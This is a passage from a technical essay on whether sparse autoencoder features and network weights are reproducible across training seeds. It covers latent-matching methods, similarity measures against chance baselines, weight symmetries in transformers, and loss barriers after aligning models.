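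Finally, an analyst can avoid the problem by using only quantities that don't depend on labels. These include predictions and the probability that two observations belong to the same group, which Egidi and colleagues estimate as the share of samples in which they are grouped together. For SAEs, they include explained variance, the effect of the reconstruction on the model's loss, and the relative distances between inputs, which Shi and colleagues studied in linear autoencoders. These quantities require no matching, but they can't show that a particular latent recurs.

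### How to match two SAEs

Let $a_1,\dots,a_F$ and $b_1,\dots,b_F$ be the decoder vectors, scaled to length one, of two SAEs trained on the same activations. Matching starts with computing the similarity matrix $S_{ij} = \cos(a_i, b_j)$. The latents are then paired, and a pair counts as a match if its similarity reaches some threshold, often 0.7.

There are two common ways to do the pairing. Nearest-neighbour matching gives each $a_i$ the most similar $b_j$, even if another latent already has it. Hungarian matching finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose the two SAEs have three latents each, and

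$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0.90 & 0.85 & 0.10\\ 0.88 & 0.30 & 0.20\\ 0.10 & 0.20 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs $a_1$ with $b_1$ (0.90), $a_2$ also with $b_1$ (0.88), and $a_3$ with $b_3$ (0.75). It uses $b_1$ twice and never uses $b_2$. Of the six one-to-one pairings, the best pairs $a_1$ with $b_2$, $a_2$ with $b_1$ and $a_3$ with $b_3$, for a total of $0.85+0.88+0.75=2.48$. A greedy method would choose the diagonal pairing, which totals only 1.95, because it takes the 0.90 first and leaves $a_2$ with $b_2$ at 0.30.

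At a threshold of 0.7, both nearest-neighbour and Hungarian matching find three matches. At 0.87, nearest-neighbour matching finds two and Hungarian matching finds one. Hungarian matching can also miss a match because it maximises total similarity regardless of the threshold. If the similarity matrix has rows $(0.72, 0.69)$ and $(0.69, 0.10)$, it selects the two pairs at 0.69 and finds no match at 0.7, although $a_1$ and $b_1$ have a similarity of 0.72.

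A repeated match often means that the first SAE has two latents where the second has one. Whether both should count as found depends on the question, but a researcher who wants to show that two dictionaries are the same should not allow repeated matches. Zhu and Fan describe a similar fault in a relabelling method based on clustering, which can put two components of one sample in the same cluster. The usual response is to discard the sample.

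Hungarian matching takes more computation than nearest-neighbour matching. Its running time can grow with the cube of $F$, or about four trillion steps for $F=16{,}384$, while nearest-neighbour matching needs only one pass through the matrix. In the main setting of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, which used SAEs of that size on GPT-2, the two methods matched nearly the same latents, with a Jaccard index of 0.978 between the two sets.

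Cosines between decoder vectors are meaningful in a tool rerun because both SAEs write into the same activation space. Separately trained networks have residual streams with unrelated coordinates, so researchers can't compare their decoder vectors directly. They can instead run both networks on the same text and use the correlation between two units' activations as $S_{ij}$, or first align the networks by their weights. The pairing and the threshold then work as before.

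### The measures

Paulo and Belrose run Hungarian matching twice, once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. They call a latent shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. They require both because two latents could write the same direction in response to different text.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports this measure and two looser ones, the average best cosine and the fraction of latents whose best cosine exceeds 0.7. It excludes collapsed latents, which it defines as those whose encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine of 0.1 or less. Such exclusions can change the result a lot. For example, if 500 of an SAE's 1,000 latents are dead and 300 of the live ones recur, the recurrence rate is 30% over all latents and 60% over live ones.

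The pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC, has no threshold. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that papers should report consistency of this kind as standard, alongside reconstruction and sparsity. If $\pi$ is the Hungarian pairing,

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F} |\cos(a_i, b_{\pi(i)})|.$$

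In the example above, the PW-MCC is $2.48/3 \approx 0.83$. The average best cosine is slightly higher, at 0.84, and is never lower than the PW-MCC if both use absolute values.

These measures describe a pair of SAEs, whereas the reappearance probability in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* describes a single latent. It is the chance that a new run contains a latent similar enough to latent $i$ of the anchor run:

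$$p_i = \Pr\Big(\max_j \cos(a_i, b_j) \ge 0.7\Big).$$

The estimate is the fraction of reruns in which this happens. In the main experiment, which used 95 reruns, a latent counted as stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of them (91 or more) and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5% (four or fewer). All the runs used the training data in the same order, so these rates reflect only differences in the SAE's starting weights.

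A cosine threshold of 0.7 is fairly loose, since it allows an angle of about 46 degrees. If a latent in run 1 matches one in run 2, and that one matches a latent in run 3, the latents in runs 1 and 3 may still be at right angles. A latent that is an equal blend of two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.707 with each, so it counts as a match for both. Tajfar and Tajfar (2026) prove a general version in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?* If $\theta$ is the smallest angle between any two true features (ignoring sign), no latent can match two of them at a threshold above $\cos(\theta/2)$. This limit is 0.707 for perpendicular features and higher for features that are closer together.

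### When a mean and a fraction disagree

PW-MCC and the share of latents that match at a threshold can rank pairs of SAEs differently. Suppose that in one pair every latent has a partner with similarity 0.69, while in another pair half the latents have perfect partners and the rest have partners at 0.2. The first pair has the higher PW-MCC, 0.69 against 0.60, but at a threshold of 0.7 none of its latents match, compared with half of the second pair's.

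Trained SAEs can show the same reversal. Tajfar and Tajfar trained three SAEs from different seeds on synthetic data built from 384 known features, and scored each SAE by how well it recovered those features. After 5,000 training steps, seed 0 ranked first by average best cosine (0.935, against 0.934 for seed 1 and 0.933 for seed 2) but last by the fraction of features recovered at a threshold of 0.9 (83.6%, against 84.6% and 84.9%). These gaps are tiny, and I would not call any of the three SAEs better.

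*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) shows why the choice of measure matters. It reports 200 sparse autoencoder (SAE) fits, across ten settings, to synthetic data with 256 true features. Reconstruction error was close to its minimum, but at a cosine threshold of 0.95, the SAEs recovered at most 3.6% of the features in any setting. The median best cosine, averaged over the runs in a setting, was between 0.47 and 0.73, which might look like partial success on its own.

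The mean best cosine is the average of the fraction recovered over every threshold from 0 to 1, so a plot of that fraction against the threshold shows both scores. A paper without room for the plot can report one number of each kind. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) did this for an SAE with only 15 latents, trained from five seeds. On average, 14 of the 15 latents (93.3%) matched at a threshold of 0.7, and the mean cosine was 0.886.

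### What chance would produce

Two dictionaries of random vectors also have some similarity. The cosine between two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, and is close to Gaussian when $d$ is large. The largest of $F$ independent draws from a standard Gaussian is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln F}$. The best cosine that a latent finds by luck among $F$ random vectors is therefore roughly

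$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln F}{d}}.$$

For $F=16{,}384$ and $d=768$, the formula gives about 0.16, slightly above the 0.14 from a more exact calculation. An average best cosine of 0.2 in this setting would be mostly due to chance, but a cosine of 0.7 would essentially never occur by chance.

Chance matters much more in toy problems with few dimensions. In a plane, a random direction has about a 95% chance of lying within 46 degrees of at least one of ten others, so a match at a cosine of 0.7 is almost no evidence of a shared component. Even in 128 dimensions, chance matches can affect an average. An early post on SAEs, *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, found that best cosines against a larger dictionary clustered near 0.3 and near 1. The activations had 128 dimensions and the dictionaries ranged from 256 to 8,192 latents, for which the formula gives a best cosine of 0.29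 to 0.38 by chance. The post's tentative explanation was that the low group consisted of dead neurons or noise, and random vectors would indeed fall at about that level.

In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu calculated the chance level more precisely, with predictions within 0.03% of measured values for 128 to 1,024 dimensions. Liu then trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but the average best-match cosine similarity between SAEs from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73. That is only 2.44 times chance, so the chance level was about 0.30.

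Ratios like this are hard to compare across models because the chance level varies, so a higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean better agreement. On one layer of Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions, Liu's SAEs reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance. With a dictionary of 8,192 vectors, the formula puts chance at 0.13, so even 4.7 times chance would be a cosine of only about 0.6. Reporting the similarity and the chance level side by side is clearer.

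*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares every measure with the score that random dictionaries get on it, because the chance level depends on the matching method. Random dictionaries score lower under Hungarian matching, which doesn't allow two latents to share a match. When the SAEs had limited training on a stored set of activations, reconstruction could look converged while the similarity of their decoders was within 1.5% of the chance level. A researcher who monitored only the reconstruction loss could therefore stop training too early and interpret latents that are about as similar across runs as random vectors.

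Random vectors are too easy a baseline because activations don't spread evenly over all their dimensions, so two SAEs trained on them will favour the same regions even if they share no features. If all the decoder vectors lay at random within the same 50-dimensional subspace, the best match among 16,384 would have a cosine similarity of about 0.5. A better control is to train SAEs in the same way on a randomly initialised network, as *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* did with GPT-2. Over a wide range of thresholds, SAEs on the trained model kept a large group of stable latents, while on the random model that group collapsed. Automatic interpretation did not reliably distinguish the two, since latents from the random model could still get high scores.

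*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a similar weakness in other common evaluations. Its baselines were SAEs with some parts frozen at their random starting values, or kept close to them, and the rest trained. They scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for causal editing, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. Matching across seeds would easily detect a frozen decoder, because frozen decoders from different seeds would agree only at the chance level. But two from the same seed would agree perfectly without having learned anything, which is another reason not to reuse a seed.

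High similarity can also be temporary. Liu tried resampling, a common technique that reinitializes dead latents during training. The average best cosine similarity between seeds jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below that of SAEs trained without resampling. Liu attributes the spike to the training procedure rather than learned structure.

### Whether matched latents do the same thing

Two latents can have similar decoder vectors but fire on different inputs or affect the network differently. In the null-calibrated study, longer training raised decoder similarity, but agreement in the latents' activations and effects lagged behind.

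*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore adds an output test. The test ablates a latent in one SAE, removing its contribution from the activations, and compares the effect on the network's output with the effect of ablating its partner in the other SAE. The paper recommends reporting how many pairs pass this test alongside how many have a high decoder cosine. In DINOv2, a vision model, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11, so a single cosine threshold may mean different things at different depths. The cosine is enough to support a claim that two SAEs found the same direction, but the output test is worth the extra computing when someone plans to use the latent to change the model's behaviour.

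### How many runs are enough

A feature that turns up in every rerun might still be absent from many future ones. If its true recurrence rate is $p$, it appears in all of $n$ independent reruns with probability $p^n$. The 95% lower bound on $p$ is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a feature recurs in every rerun, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on its recurrence rate is about 0.55 for 5 reruns, 0.86 for 20, and 0.97 for 95. Comparing two seeds provides only one rerun, so a successful match gives a bound of 0.05. Showing at the same confidence level that a feature recurs at least 99% of the time would take 299 reruns without a failure. A feature missing from all 5 reruns could still have a recurrence rate as high as 0.45.

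A few failures lower the bound noticeably. Some of the stable latents in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reappeared in only 91 of 95 reruns, which gives a bound of about 0.91.

These bounds apply to a feature that the researcher chose before seeing the reruns. An SAE has thousands of latents, and some will recur in every rerun by luck. Among 1,000 latents that each have a recurrence rate of one half, about 31 would appear in all of five reruns. If someone selected those 31 afterward and quoted the bound of 0.55 for each, the bound would be too high for all of them, because their true rate is one half.

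Measuring recurrence from an anchor run also creates a bias. The rates are correct for the latents in that run, but they overstate how reproducible the whole pool of possible features is. If ten of 100 possible features appear in 90% of runs and the other ninety appear in 10%, a typical run contains nine of each kind. The features in that run have an average recurrence rate of 50%, but the average over all 100 is 18%.

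When researchers compare every run with every other, the number of comparisons grows quickly. Nine seeds give 36 pairs, but each run appears in eight of them, so one bad run lowers eight scores at once. Suppose the similarity of runs $r$ and $s$ is

$$m + u_r + u_s + e_{rs},$$

where $u_r$ is a quirk of run $r$ with variance $\sigma_u^2$, and $e_{rs}$ is independent noise with variance $\sigma_e^2$. The average over all pairs of $n$ runs has variance

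$$\frac{4\sigma_u^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma_e^2}{n(n-1)}.$$

If the quirks dominate, the average over all 36 pairs of nine runs has variance $4\sigma_u^2/9$. Treating the pairs as independent would give $2\sigma_u^2/36$, which is eight times too small, so the error bars would be nearly three times too narrow. The 36 pairs carry about as much information as 4.5 independent ones, which is why the null-calibrated study treats its pairs as dependent. A simple way to account for the dependence is to leave out one run at a time and measure how much the average changes. Comparing every run with one fixed anchor also avoids the problem, as long as the conclusion is only about the anchor's latents.

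### Features that change status while the average stays still

Tajfar and Tajfar show that SAEs trained from different seeds can match the true features equally well on average but recover different ones. In their synthetic data, each data point combined three of the 384 features in a 100-dimensional space, and each SAE had 1,024 latents. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had an absolute cosine of at least 0.927 with it. After 10,000 training steps, the average best cosine differed by at most 0.0054 between the three seeds, but 55% of the features were recovered by only one or two of them.

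Most of this turnover does not show up in the totals. Seeds 0 and 2 recovered 25% and 22% of the features, a difference of just 12 features, but 134 features changed status between them. The three runs agreed only slightly more than expected by chance. If each seed had recovered its share of the features at random, some but not all seeds would have recovered 59% of them, compared with the 55% observed.

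The choice of threshold partly explains the instability. The threshold cosine of 0.927 is an angle of 22 degrees, and the average best cosine of 0.90 is about 26 degrees, so many features were close enough to the threshold that a small shift could move them across it. At a threshold of 0.8, each seed recovered at least 97% of the features. The seeds therefore affected how precisely the SAEs recovered the features more than whether they found them. These results don't show that half the features in a trained SAE are accidents of the seed, but a published list of "recovered features" from one of these runs can't be expected to match the list from the next.

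Tajfar and Tajfar also looked for a way to certify that a feature's status would stay the same when the dictionary changed. Their best certificate adds two angles. If a latent in one SAE lies within $\alpha$ degrees of a true feature, and a latent in the other SAE lies within $\beta$ degrees of the first latent, then the second latent lies within $\alpha+\beta$ degrees of the feature. The feature is certain to remain recovered if $\alpha+\beta$ is at most 22 degrees. On dictionaries they had perturbed slightly by hand, the certificate covered many features and was never wrong. Across training seeds, it certified no features as recovered. It also certified none between two checkpoints from one run, where the latents near a typical recovered feature had moved by about 21 degrees, leaving only about 1 degree for $\alpha$.

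## Changes to the weights that leave the function alone

Training a network again produces new weights, and two sets of weights can look completely different while computing exactly the same function. The changes that turn one such set into another belong in $G$, the group of harmless changes in the definition of identifiability. If one of these changes can make a true claim about a neuron false, then the network's function doesn't determine whether the claim is true.

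### Neurons

A layer of hidden neurons computes

$$f(x) = \sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x + b_j).$$

Neuron $j$ reads the input through the weights $w_j$ and the bias $b_j$, and writes its value along the vector $a_j$. The terms of a sum can come in any order, so reordering the neurons along with all their weights leaves $f$ unchanged, which is called permutation symmetry. A layer of $d$ neurons has $d!$ orderings, or about $10^{5894}$ for the 2,048 neurons in one layer of Pythia-70M.

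ReLU neurons have a continuous freedom as well. Since $\sigma(\alpha z) = \alpha\,\sigma(z)$ for any $\alpha>0$, the change

$$(w_j, b_j, a_j) \to (\alpha w_j,\ \alpha b_j,\ a_j/\alpha)$$

has no effect on the output. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts one such free scale for every hidden neuron. A neuron's activations can therefore all become 100 times larger without changing what the network does, so "this neuron fires strongly" has a meaning only relative to the same neuron's other activations. In a deep network, as *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) sets out, each weight changes by the scale of the neuron it enters divided by the scale of the neuron it leaves.

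In a tanh network, the sign of each neuron is arbitrary. Because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, reversing the signs of $w_j$, $b_j$ and $a_j$ together leaves the network's function unchanged. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) uses this fact in its proofs. A neuron that is positive on French text could therefore be negative on it in another network that computes the same function.

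GPT-2 and Pythia use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, find that GELU layers allow only reordering. Many newer language models use gated layers, which multiply two signals:

$$\big(\phi(xW_{\text{gate}})\odot xW_{\text{up}}\big)W_{\text{down}}.$$

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, note that in a gated MLP you can multiply any column of $W_{\text{up}}$ by a nonzero number and divide the matching row of $W_{\text{down}}$ by it without changing the function. So the size and sign of a gated neuron's value are arbitrary.

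Some models replace the single MLP with several "experts" and a gate that weights their outputs. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2025) proves that, apart from special cases, the gate allows only two kinds of change that preserve the function. The experts can be reordered along with their scores, and every expert's score can shift by the same amount. Each expert also keeps the symmetries of its own neurons.

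### Attention heads and the residual stream

An attention head turns the vector at each position into a query and a key, and position $m$ attends to position $n$ according to the dot product of its query with $n$'s key. If the rows of $X$ are the vectors at the different positions, the scores are

$$XW_Q\,(XW_K)^\top = X\,(W_QW_K^\top)\,X^\top.$$

The query and key matrices appear only in the product $W_QW_K^{\top}$. For any invertible matrix $M$, replacing $W_Q$ with $W_QM$ and $W_K$ with $W_K(M^{-1})^{\top}$ leaves this product unchanged. Similarly, for any invertible matrix $N$, replacing the value matrix $W_V$ with $W_VN$ and the output matrix $W_O$ with $N^{-1}W_O$ leaves $W_VW_O$ unchanged. Reordering the heads in a layer also leaves the layer's output unchanged, because the layer sums the heads' outputs.

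In a head with 64 dimensions, $M$ has 4,096 free parameters. "Dimension 7 of the query" has no fixed meaning, because a change of basis can mix it with the other 63 dimensions.

Rotary position encoding, which many current models use, narrows this freedom. It splits the query and key dimensions into pairs and turns each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. A rotation $R_{m-n}$ then sits between the query and key weights:

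$$(x_mW_Q)\,R_{m-n}\,(x_nW_K)^\top.$$

A change of basis $M$ now preserves the function only if $MRM^{-1}=R$ for every distance between tokens. If the pairs of dimensions rotate at different speeds, $M$ can only rotate and scale within each pair, which leaves 64 free numbers out of the 4,096. This fixes the two-dimensional plane for each pair, although the individual query dimensions within it are still arbitrary. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) proves that rotary attention has no further symmetries and that the freedom to change basis between values and outputs is as large as before.

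The residual stream has the most freedom. Most models normalise the stream before each layer reads it. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which depends only on the vector's length. Rotation preserves length, so rotating the vector before or after normalising it gives the same result. Let $Q$ be any rotation of the stream. If $Q$ follows every matrix that writes to the stream, including the token embeddings, and $Q^\top$ precedes every matrix that reads from it, including the final output matrix, the layers receive the same inputs as before. In a stream with 512 dimensions, $Q$ has 130,816 free parameters.

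RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, which would break the symmetry, so Li and Shen move the gains into the next weight matrix. Pythia and GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, but it can be converted to RMSNorm in a similar way without changing the function. Li and Shen also allow the whole stream to be multiplied by a positive number, which the normalisation cancels.

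### When the function determines the weights

Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that if two irreducible networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons agree on every input, they differ only in the order and signs of their neurons. A network is irreducible if no neuron has input weights or output weights that are all zero, and no two neurons have the same input weights and bias up to sign.

With a single input $t$, the reason is easy to see. If $t$ may be a complex number, $a\tanh(wt+b)$ becomes infinite at the points

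$$t = \frac{-b + i\pi(k+\tfrac12)}{w}, \qquad k = 0, \pm1, \pm2, \dots$$

These points lie on a vertical line at $-b/w$, with gaps of $\pi/|w|$, and near each of them the function grows like $a/w$ divided by the distance. The function therefore determines $b/w$, $|w|$ and $a/w$, which fix the neuron except for flipping the signs of $a$, $w$ and $b$ together. Charles Fefferman used the same kind of evidence for deep tanh networks. *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) describes his result as the first of its kind for more than one hidden layer. His result requires conditions on the architecture and excludes special values of the weights. *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019) later obtained uniqueness under much milder conditions on the weights, for a broad class of other activation functions.

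The conditions matter because real networks can violate them. If two neurons have identical input weights and biases, their output weights affect the function only through their sum, which can be split between the neurons in any way. The same is true of the weights on two identical components of a mixture model.

ReLU networks are harder. A ReLU network's function is made of flat pieces, and each neuron in the first hidden layer produces a bend where it switches on. The bend reveals $w$ and $b$ up to scale, but not on which side the neuron is active. Usually the rest of the function settles that, but not always:

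$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2).$$

The two sides are equal because $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=z$ and the three inputs add up to zero. Each neuron on the left is active exactly where its counterpart on the right is inactive. No reordering or positive rescaling of the neurons turns one network into the other.

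That example needs weights that cancel exactly, so random weights would almost never produce it. Depth creates hidden symmetries that are less rare. Suppose a neuron in the second hidden layer has only negative input weights and a negative bias. Its inputs come from ReLU neurons and are never negative, so it never fires. Small changes to any of its weights therefore leave the network's function unchanged.

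*Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes four mechanisms that produce hidden symmetries. It also proves that when no hidden layer is narrower than the input, there is a positive-volume set of weights without hidden symmetries. The paper cites a 2020 theorem by David Rolnick and Konrad Kording that gives conditions under which one can recover a ReLU network's weights from its outputs, up to the order and scaling of its neurons. A particular trained network may not meet these conditions.

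All these theorems also assume that two networks agree on every possible input, whereas real inputs cover only part of the space. If one pixel is black in every image, its weights can take any value. More generally, if the inputs to a layer lie in a subspace, adding a vector perpendicular to the subspace to $w_j$ changes nothing on those inputs. Researchers have tried to give each neuron a fixed identity by freezing some of its weights at random values that are the same in every run. This removes permutation symmetry in theory, but features don't always return to the same neurons. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that on low-dimensional data, neurons with different frozen weights can often still represent the same features. According to the paper, a feature should return to the same neuron only if other neurons would need much larger weights to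 represent it.

### Which axes mean something

Reordering neurons is harmless because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, but rotating them can change the function. ReLU turns $(1,-1)$ into $(1,0)$. If we first rotate $(1,-1)$ by 45 degrees, we get $(\sqrt2,0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns $(1,-1)$. The results differ, so the neuron axes are special. A neuron may still not stand for one thing, but a claim about neuron 300 at least refers to something that doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of basis. The architecture doesn't give the coordinates of the residual stream this status.

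Training may still favour particular axes of the residual stream. Plain gradient descent treats all directions alike, so rotating the stream at the start of training would rotate the whole run with it. Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients, and those sizes depend on the choice of axes. In 2023, Nelson Elhage, Robert Lasenby and Chris Olah at Anthropic studied why individual residual coordinates seem to matter in trained transformers, and tentatively attributed it to this scaling.

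Theory also suggests that AdamW (Adam with weight decay) should favour some axes where Muon, a newer optimiser, does not. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds on proofs that, if training converges, AdamW limits the largest single entry of the weights, while Muon limits how much a weight matrix can stretch any vector. A rotation can change the largest entry but not the maximum stretch. Zhang and colleagues did not measure axes in the residual stream, however. Even if Adam does create preferred axes there, it applies the same rule to every coordinate, so which coordinate a feature lands on should still depend on the seed.

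### Interpolating between aligned networks

If two seeds produced networks that differed only by these symmetries, some combination of the symmetries would make their weights identical. A weaker test is to average the weights, but without alignment this can fail even for two copies of one network. For example, the function $|x|$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, with input weights $1$ and $-1$. Swapping the neurons gives input weights $-1$ and $1$. Averaging the two networks gives input weights of zero, so the averaged network outputs zero everywhere.

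Researchers measure the damage with the loss barrier. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the two sets of weights and $L$ is the loss, the barrier is

$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le1} L\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\theta_B\big) - \tfrac12\big(L(\theta_A)+L(\theta_B)\big).$$

Two networks with a barrier near zero are linearly mode connected. A high barrier before alignment is not evidence that the networks differ. For example, the two-weight autoencoder from the first section reconstructs its input perfectly whenever $ab=1$, but averaging the solutions $(10, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 10)$ gives $(5.05, 5.05)$, whose product is about 25.5. In *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) derive cases in which the barrier between perfect solutions has no upper limit.

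Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that reordering neurons would be enough to remove the barriers between separately trained networks. Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues then achieved this with a method called Git Re-Basin, but only for networks with layer normalisation that were 16 to 32 times wider than usual. Later work extended the result to other kinds of normalisation. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026), the source for this history, reports that large barriers remained after alignment in image classifiers at one or two times the usual width.

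Aligning transformers requires the larger set of symmetries. Theus and colleagues trained small vision transformers and small GPT-2 models from scratch, then aligned them by reordering neurons and heads and rotating the residual stream. Their best method adjusts these transformations by gradient descent to lower the averaged network's loss. Reorderings alone reduced the barrier between the GPT-2 models from 4.35 to 1.58, and including rotations reduced it to 0.41. Li and Shen added the changes of basis inside heads, transformed both networks instead of one, and used public models with up to 7 billion parameters.

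| Pair of models | Barrier before | Barrier after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformers (CIFAR-10) | 1.69 | 0.00 | Theus and colleagues |
| Small GPT-2 models | 4.35 | 0.41 | Theus and colleagues |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 0.18 | Li and Shen |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 0.23 | Li and Shen |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 | Li and Shen |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | 1.53 | Li and Shen |

These large reductions show that much of the apparent distance between two trained transformers comes from arbitrary coordinates. Li and Shen go further and describe large models as "symmetry-related representations". Their results don't support this if it means that the models are equivalent, because the merged Pythia-1B was less accurate than an original model. It scored 64.4% on SciQ, a science test, compared with 83.9% for the original, and 37.2% on ARC-Easy, another science test, compared with 56.7%.

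The reported barriers may also be too low. Li and Shen fitted the transformations on text from WikiText and measured the loss on other text from the same collection. A mixture of 90% of one Pythia-1B model and 10% of the other had a perplexity of 13.0 there, better than either original (17.7 and 17.6), probably because the fitting had adapted the mixtures to WikiText. An equal mixture had a perplexity of 22.3. Measuring from the 90% mixture instead of the originals raises the barrier from the reported 0.23 to about 0.54. The models in each Pythia pair also differed in training data, because one was trained on a version of the corpus without duplicates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the seed.

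A barrier of exactly zero means that the average of two networks works, which can happen even when their weights differ somewhat. In Kiss and colleagues' widest main setting, moving a network 10% of the way towards an aligned partner raised accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average, while moving it in a random direction had no such effect. The partners were therefore not exact copies, since moving towards a copy would have changed nothing.

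Judging by current alignment methods, two networks trained from different seeds are not generally the same network up to weight changes that leave the function alone. A better search could still find a closer alignment, so the differences that remain after alignment are an upper limit on the differences that such changes can't remove.

### One rotation between nine Pythia models

If the residual stream's axes are arbitrary, an SAE trained on one network should fail on another until someone rotates the activations. McCann (2026) tested this in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* on nine copies of Pythia-70M trained from different seeds. McCann, an independent researcher, also presented the results in a forum post, *Features of SAEs are universal*.

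McCann trained an SAE on the first model and applied it to the activations of the others on the same text. The explained variance, averaged over models, ranged from 0.75 down to −2.11, depending on the layer. A negative value is worse than always predicting the average activation. McCann then found the rotation $R$ that brought the two models' activations closest together,

$$R = \arg\min_{O^\top O = I}\|A_2O - A_1\|_F,$$

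where the rows of $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the two models' activations on the same tokens. With the rotated activations, the same SAE explained 0.85 to 0.99 of the variance.

This is good evidence that the coordinates differ, but weaker evidence that the features agree. In a much smaller transformer that McCann also studied, the SAE explained 0.94 to 0.98 of the variance of random Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations, so matching those two statistics is apparently enough for a high score. A stricter test is whether each latent fires on the same tokens in both models. The rotation raised the average correlation from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, so it recovers some of the features' behaviour but far from all of it.

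One of McCann's numbers is hard to reconcile with the rotation. Before any rotation, the decoder vectors of SAEs trained separately on different seeds had an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 at intermediate layers. If the spaces were randomly rotated relative to each other, the best cosine among 4,096 latents in 512 dimensions should be about 0.16. If all the SAEs started from the same random decoder vectors and those vectors changed little during training, the cosines would be high even if the SAEs hadn't learned the same features.

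McCann also argues that $R$ is statistically indistinguishable from a uniformly random rotation, and asks readers to scrutinise this claim. $R$ lies at the expected distance from the identity, $\sqrt{2\cdot512}=32$, and its eigenvalues are spread evenly around the unit circle. These two tests don't rule out a reordering of the coordinates, because shifting every coordinate along by one place passes both. McCann rules out reorderings separately, by showing that the nearest one is about as far from $R$ as it would be from a random matrix. This suggests that any axes Adam prefers are weak in Pythia-70M or involve few coordinates. Theus and colleagues likewise found that the rotations between their models looked arbitrary.

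The small transformer that tracks nested brackets is the clearest case of networks that still differ after alignment. McCann trained five copies that shared their input and output weights and behaved almost identically. McCann then searched for reorderings, rescalings and rotations that would align the copies, but the worst-matching weight matrix still had a mean squared difference of at least 0.26, against a target of 0.001. The same components did not reliably do the same work even though the copies had similar activations, since the effects of removing individual components correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 between copies.

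### What each kind of claim survives

For the residual stream, *Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers* (2025) recommends reporting quantities that no rotation can change, such as the lengths of vectors, the cosines between them and the angles between subspaces. Rescaling the whole stream changes the lengths but not their ratios. If a symmetry can change whether a claim holds, the two networks must be aligned before anyone can check the claim in the second. Even a claim that holds under every symmetry can fail in a retrained network, because that network may compute something different.

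The table applies the exact symmetries to common kinds of claim. The rows about heads assume that the researcher has already matched the heads, since heads can also be reordered.

| Claim about | Reordering neurons | Rescaling or flipping a neuron | New basis inside a head | Rotating the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A numbered neuron | No | Yes, except the size or sign of its activation | Yes | Yes |
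| A neuron, up to reordering | Yes | Yes, except the size or sign of its activation | Yes | Yes |
| A single query dimension | Yes | Yes | No (with rotary encoding, its plane survives) | Yes |
| A query–key product | Yes | Yes | Yes | Its attention scores and singular values survive, its entries don't |
| A residual direction, given by coordinates | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A residual subspace, given by coordinates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only its dimension survives |
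| The angle between two residual directions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

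## What two models with the same outputs must share

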